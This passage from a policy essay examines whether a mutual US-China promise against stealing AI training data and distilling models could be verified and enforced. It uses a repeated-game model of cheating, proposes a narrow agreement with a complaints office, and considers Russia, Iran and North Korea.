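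This method works less well between states. As in the earlier example of the 20,000 stolen answers, an American developer that found its own mistakes in a Chinese model would still have to rule out distillation and then show that a government was involved. In the Beijing dubbing case, investigators worked out what had happened by examining the suspect's computers and comparing software traces, database logs and finished orders. American investigators can't do this in China without Chinese help.

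Providers can notice the bulk collection of model output more easily. Just Security recounts that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. But even these accusations can be disputed. Khalid notes that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 and that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Braden Hancock, of the Laude Institute, said Moonshot did not have enough time to build K3 from Fable's answers. He is probably right that 15 days is too short to build a whole model, but it might be long enough to refine a nearly finished one with a small set of answers, and Moonshot might have had some access earlier.

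Even a state that admits breaking the promise would have trouble proving that it was complying again. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a state that has trained a model may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. The same is true of a stolen dataset. A mutual promise would therefore have to focus on future thefts rather than on returning data already taken.

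A theft has consequences only if several steps all succeed. To take invented figures, if the victim notices half of all thefts, traces 40 percent of those to a government, and is willing to act on 70 percent of the cases it traces, the chance that a theft has consequences is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 14 percent. The overall chance can be low even when the chance of success at each step is tolerable.

### Who controls the people who take the data

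China's government has shown that it can act against hackers when it wants to. The National Interest's *Why the U.S.-China Cyber Spying Ban Will Inevitably Fail*, written soon after the 2015 summit, cites a wave of arrests in 2009, when China extended its hacking laws, and a campaign in the summer of 2015 that led to about 15,000 arrests for online crimes. Those crimes ranged from hacking to spam and scams, so the arrests are better evidence of Beijing's power over petty criminals than of its power over its own intelligence officers.

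The same article argues that Chinese cyber policy was fragmented. The party, the central government, the army and the provinces each had a role, and some leaders' support for an agreement did not bind the rest. Linwei Ding's case shows how incentives can come from local government. The talent programme he applied to belonged to Shanghai's municipal government, according to China Money Network. Beijing could sincerely promise not to recruit insiders while a city kept rewarding engineers without asking what they brought with them.

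The events of 2014 to 2016 partly answer this objection. Xi's government seems to have restrained or redirected many army hackers, despite the fragmentation. Much of the hacking has since moved to the Ministry of State Security, which may be easier for national leaders to control. If so, they could keep a promise more easily and would have less excuse to blame a breach on unruly subordinates. But a central agency is better at hiding a breach that its leaders have approved.

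Neither government controls criminals like those who stole Mercor's files, but each can act against the buyers. China's new rules treat a company as an infringer if it acquires a secret that it knew or should have known was stolen, and officials may consider an unusual price or source as evidence. Chambers describes a case in which a former manager sold drawings of a steel-strip production line for 350,000 yuan. The buyer kept using them even after the seller's criminal conviction, and the Supreme People's Court ordered damages of more than 10 million yuan. If Chinese authorities applied the same rule to stolen training data, they could shrink the market for it even if they didn't catch the hackers.

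The United States would have obligations too. China complains that American companies distil its models, but the US government can't simply order them to stop. Anthropic showed how independent these companies can be when it refused the government's terms for using its models. The government can prosecute companies for theft, but a promise to stop lawful distillation would probably need new legislation. Both governments can control their own agencies well enough to promise restraint, but neither can promise as much about its companies.

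### Whether cheating pays when the two sides keep dealing

The earlier model of deterrence treated theft as a single decision. Under a mutual promise, a state that cheats also risks losing the future benefits of the agreement. Suppose a state receives a payoff r each year the agreement is in force and d each year it is not. Cheating brings an extra gain g that year. With probability p, the other side catches the cheat and ends the agreement, and the state receives d every year from then on.

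States usually care more about the present than the future. Let δ (delta) be the weight that a state puts on next year relative to this year, so that δ = 0.8 means a benefit next year is worth 80 percent as much as the same benefit now. Losing r − d every year from next year on then costs (r − d) × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which adds up to δ × (r − d) / (1 − δ). The state suffers this loss only if the other side catches it, so restraint holds if

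g ≤ δ × p × (r − d) / (1 − δ)

The same condition applies whether a state plans to cheat once or every year until someone catches it. The table shows how high p must be when g = 3. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

| Yearly benefit of the agreement (r − d) | Weight on next year (δ) | Total future loss if it ends | Smallest p that prevents cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.19 |
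| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | None |

When the yearly benefit is only 0.5, the state would cheat even if it were always caught, because it gains 3 and loses 2. Better detection can't prevent this. It is the most serious problem for a promise between the United States and China, since China seems to value American restraint so little. The last row shows that impatience has the same effect, because a leader who expects the agreement to collapse soon for other reasons has little to lose by breaking it now.

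If the chance of consequences were 14 percent, as in the earlier example, the yearly benefit would have to be about 5.4 to prevent cheating, which is more than the gain from the theft. A milder punishment would require an even larger yearly benefit. If the victim suspended the agreement for only two years after a breach, a state with a yearly benefit of 2 would lose at most 2.88, so it would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

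Mistaken accusations make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose the victim catches half of all cheating. With δ = 0.8 and a yearly benefit of 2, the expected loss from cheating is 4, so restraint holds. Now suppose the victim also has a 10 percent chance each year of wrongly blaming an honest state, perhaps because a criminal gang stole the data. The agreement will probably not last long even if both sides keep it, so each gains less by complying. The expected loss from cheating falls to about 2.3, and restraint fails.

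Penalties can make up for a small yearly benefit. If the victim also imposes an immediate penalty S whenever it catches a breach, the condition becomes g ≤ p × [S + δ × (r − d) / (1 − δ)]. With a yearly benefit of 0.5, a penalty of 4 would be enough if the victim caught at least half of all breaches. The United States could also raise r by linking the promise to something China wants, such as lower tariffs. Bessent said in November that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and a linked deal would fit that aim.

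But linking the promise to trade also makes it vulnerable to every trade dispute. ABC News reports that Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months at their September summit. If the promise depended on such a short truce, neither side would have much future cooperation to lose by breaking it. Each government might also overlook a theft to save the rest of the bargain, as the United States apparently did in 2018 when it held back sanctions during trade talks.

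The stakes in AI may change during the agreement. Patell and Guest examine a different promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but two of the problems they identify apply here. First, a shift in power can make the reward for breaking a promise far larger than any ordinary penalty. If Chinese leaders came to believe that one dataset would decide who led in AI, g could rise suddenly. A state that expected a lasting lead would also care less about the other side's future cooperation. Second, leaders and their aims change, so even a sincere promise by today's government may not reassure anyone about the next one.

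The risk of a damaged reputation probably discourages cheating only a little. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, and both governments have already accused each other of hacking so often that one more accusation would do limited damage.

On present evidence, a broad promise about training data would fail this test for China unless Washington added a credible penalty or a lasting reward. This conclusion depends on quantities that nobody has measured, and Chinese leaders could value stable relations with Washington more than their public statements suggest. But anyone who expects such a promise to hold still needs to explain what China would lose each year if the promise ended.

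### A narrow agreement

A smaller promise has better prospects because it asks each side to give up less. It could have three parts:

1. Neither government would hack AI developers or their data suppliers, or pay or recruit their staff, to take private data for the benefit of companies. If a spy agency obtained such data for security reasons, it would not pass the data to companies that sell AI.
2. The governments would discuss the collection of model output separately, starting with fake accounts and resellers.
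3. Each would name an office to receive confidential complaints and answer them within a fixed time.

The first part extends the 2015 pledge to cover theft by insiders, which its wording left out. It keeps the purpose test, despite its weaknesses, because neither government would give up spying for national security. The ban on passing data to companies at least gives investigators evidence to look for, such as a commercial model that repeats mistakes found only in the stolen data.

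Handling model output separately would keep the dispute about distillation from blocking everything else. The two governments may even share an interest in acting against the resellers that connect Chinese customers to American models. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that these services could leak data and send it abroad without authorisation, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). A Chinese engineer who pastes a company's code into such a service may reveal it to both the reseller and the American provider. Beijing might therefore be willing to close some resellers to protect Chinese data, without accepting that distillation is wrong. It might equally replace them with services it trusts, which would not help American developers.

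The complaints office would handle cases too slow or too small for the AI incident channel agreed in September. Suppose an American data supplier discovers that an intruder has copied 3,000 medical answers, and investigators trace the intrusion to a contractor in China. Under the promise, the US government would privately send the technical evidence to the Chinese office. A reasonable deadline for a first reply would be ten working days, as the 2020 trade agreement allows for assessing a complaint.

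China could then arrest the contractor without admitting any state involvement, as it reportedly did with several hackers before the 2015 summit. If the answers seemed to have reached a Chinese company, China's market regulator could inspect the company under the June rules, which let officials enter premises, copy records and seize property. Officials can also shift the burden of proof to the company, much as Chinese courts can. The United States would still have to trust what Chinese officials reported. But a refusal to investigate would be informative, and a convincing answer could keep a false accusation from ending the agreement. In the model, the office would help mainly by reducing mistakes, even if it did little to raise the chance of catching a real breach.

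A narrow promise would be easier to keep partly because the extra gain from state hacking may be modest. As long as Chinese developers can buy expert data and distil American models, they have less need of stolen files. If g were 1 instead of 3, and the yearly benefit 0.5, restraint would hold if the other side caught at least half of all breaches. That could change if American companies became much better at blocking distillation, since hacking would then be worth more. Washington would do well to seek the promise before that happens, and to make sure data suppliers are secure whether or not it succeeds.

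The narrow promise would have prevented none of the well-documented cases. No official is known to have recruited Ding, the hackers behind the Mercor breach were apparently criminals, and the six companies in the September advisory collected model output. Supporters could reply that the promise is meant for a possible future danger, in which intelligence services steal private datasets for their countries' developers. It would also give victims an agreed standard to cite, as the earlier pledges did for Australia and Britain in 2018. These small benefits would justify a few meetings and a shared office, but not a major concession on chips or tariffs.

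### Russia, Iran and North Korea

A mutual promise works through what each side stands to lose, so it is least likely to restrain states with few AI secrets of their own. For such a state, r is almost equal to d, and the condition fails however good detection is. The threat of new penalties is also weaker against Russia, Iran and North Korea, because the United States already sanctions all three heavily.

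Russia has some AI companies to protect and, as a member of the G20, accepted the 2015 rule against commercial hacking. Iran and North Korea don't belong to the G20. None of the three appears to have developers at the level of the leading American or Chinese ones, so they would find it harder to turn a stolen dataset into a competitive model, but they could still sell it. North Korea's hackers have reason to steal things they can turn into money, and the FBI blames them for the huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit, as Asia Financial's *China Cybersecurity Body Says US Hack Stole Tech Secrets* notes.

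The most likely buyers of a valuable training set are companies with the chips and engineers to use it, and most of those are in the United States and China. If both governments punished companies that bought stolen AI data, thieves everywhere would get less for it, even if North Korea promised nothing. The narrow agreement could easily include a duty to punish these buyers, since Chinese rules already forbid knowingly using a stolen secret. But a government that wanted the data could also secretly buy it from a hacker in a third country, so the ban would have to cover state agencies as well as companies.

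Washington and Beijing could also jointly press other governments. After their September summit, both said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to ABC News. This shows that they can state a common rule for a third country despite their other disagreements. It is a weak precedent for training data, though, because both have strong reasons to oppose an Iranian bomb, while China loses little if an Iranian hacker steals data from an American AI company. Beijing would be more likely to help if the thieves also targeted Chinese developers.

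Without such help, American companies would have to rely mainly on their own defences against these states.
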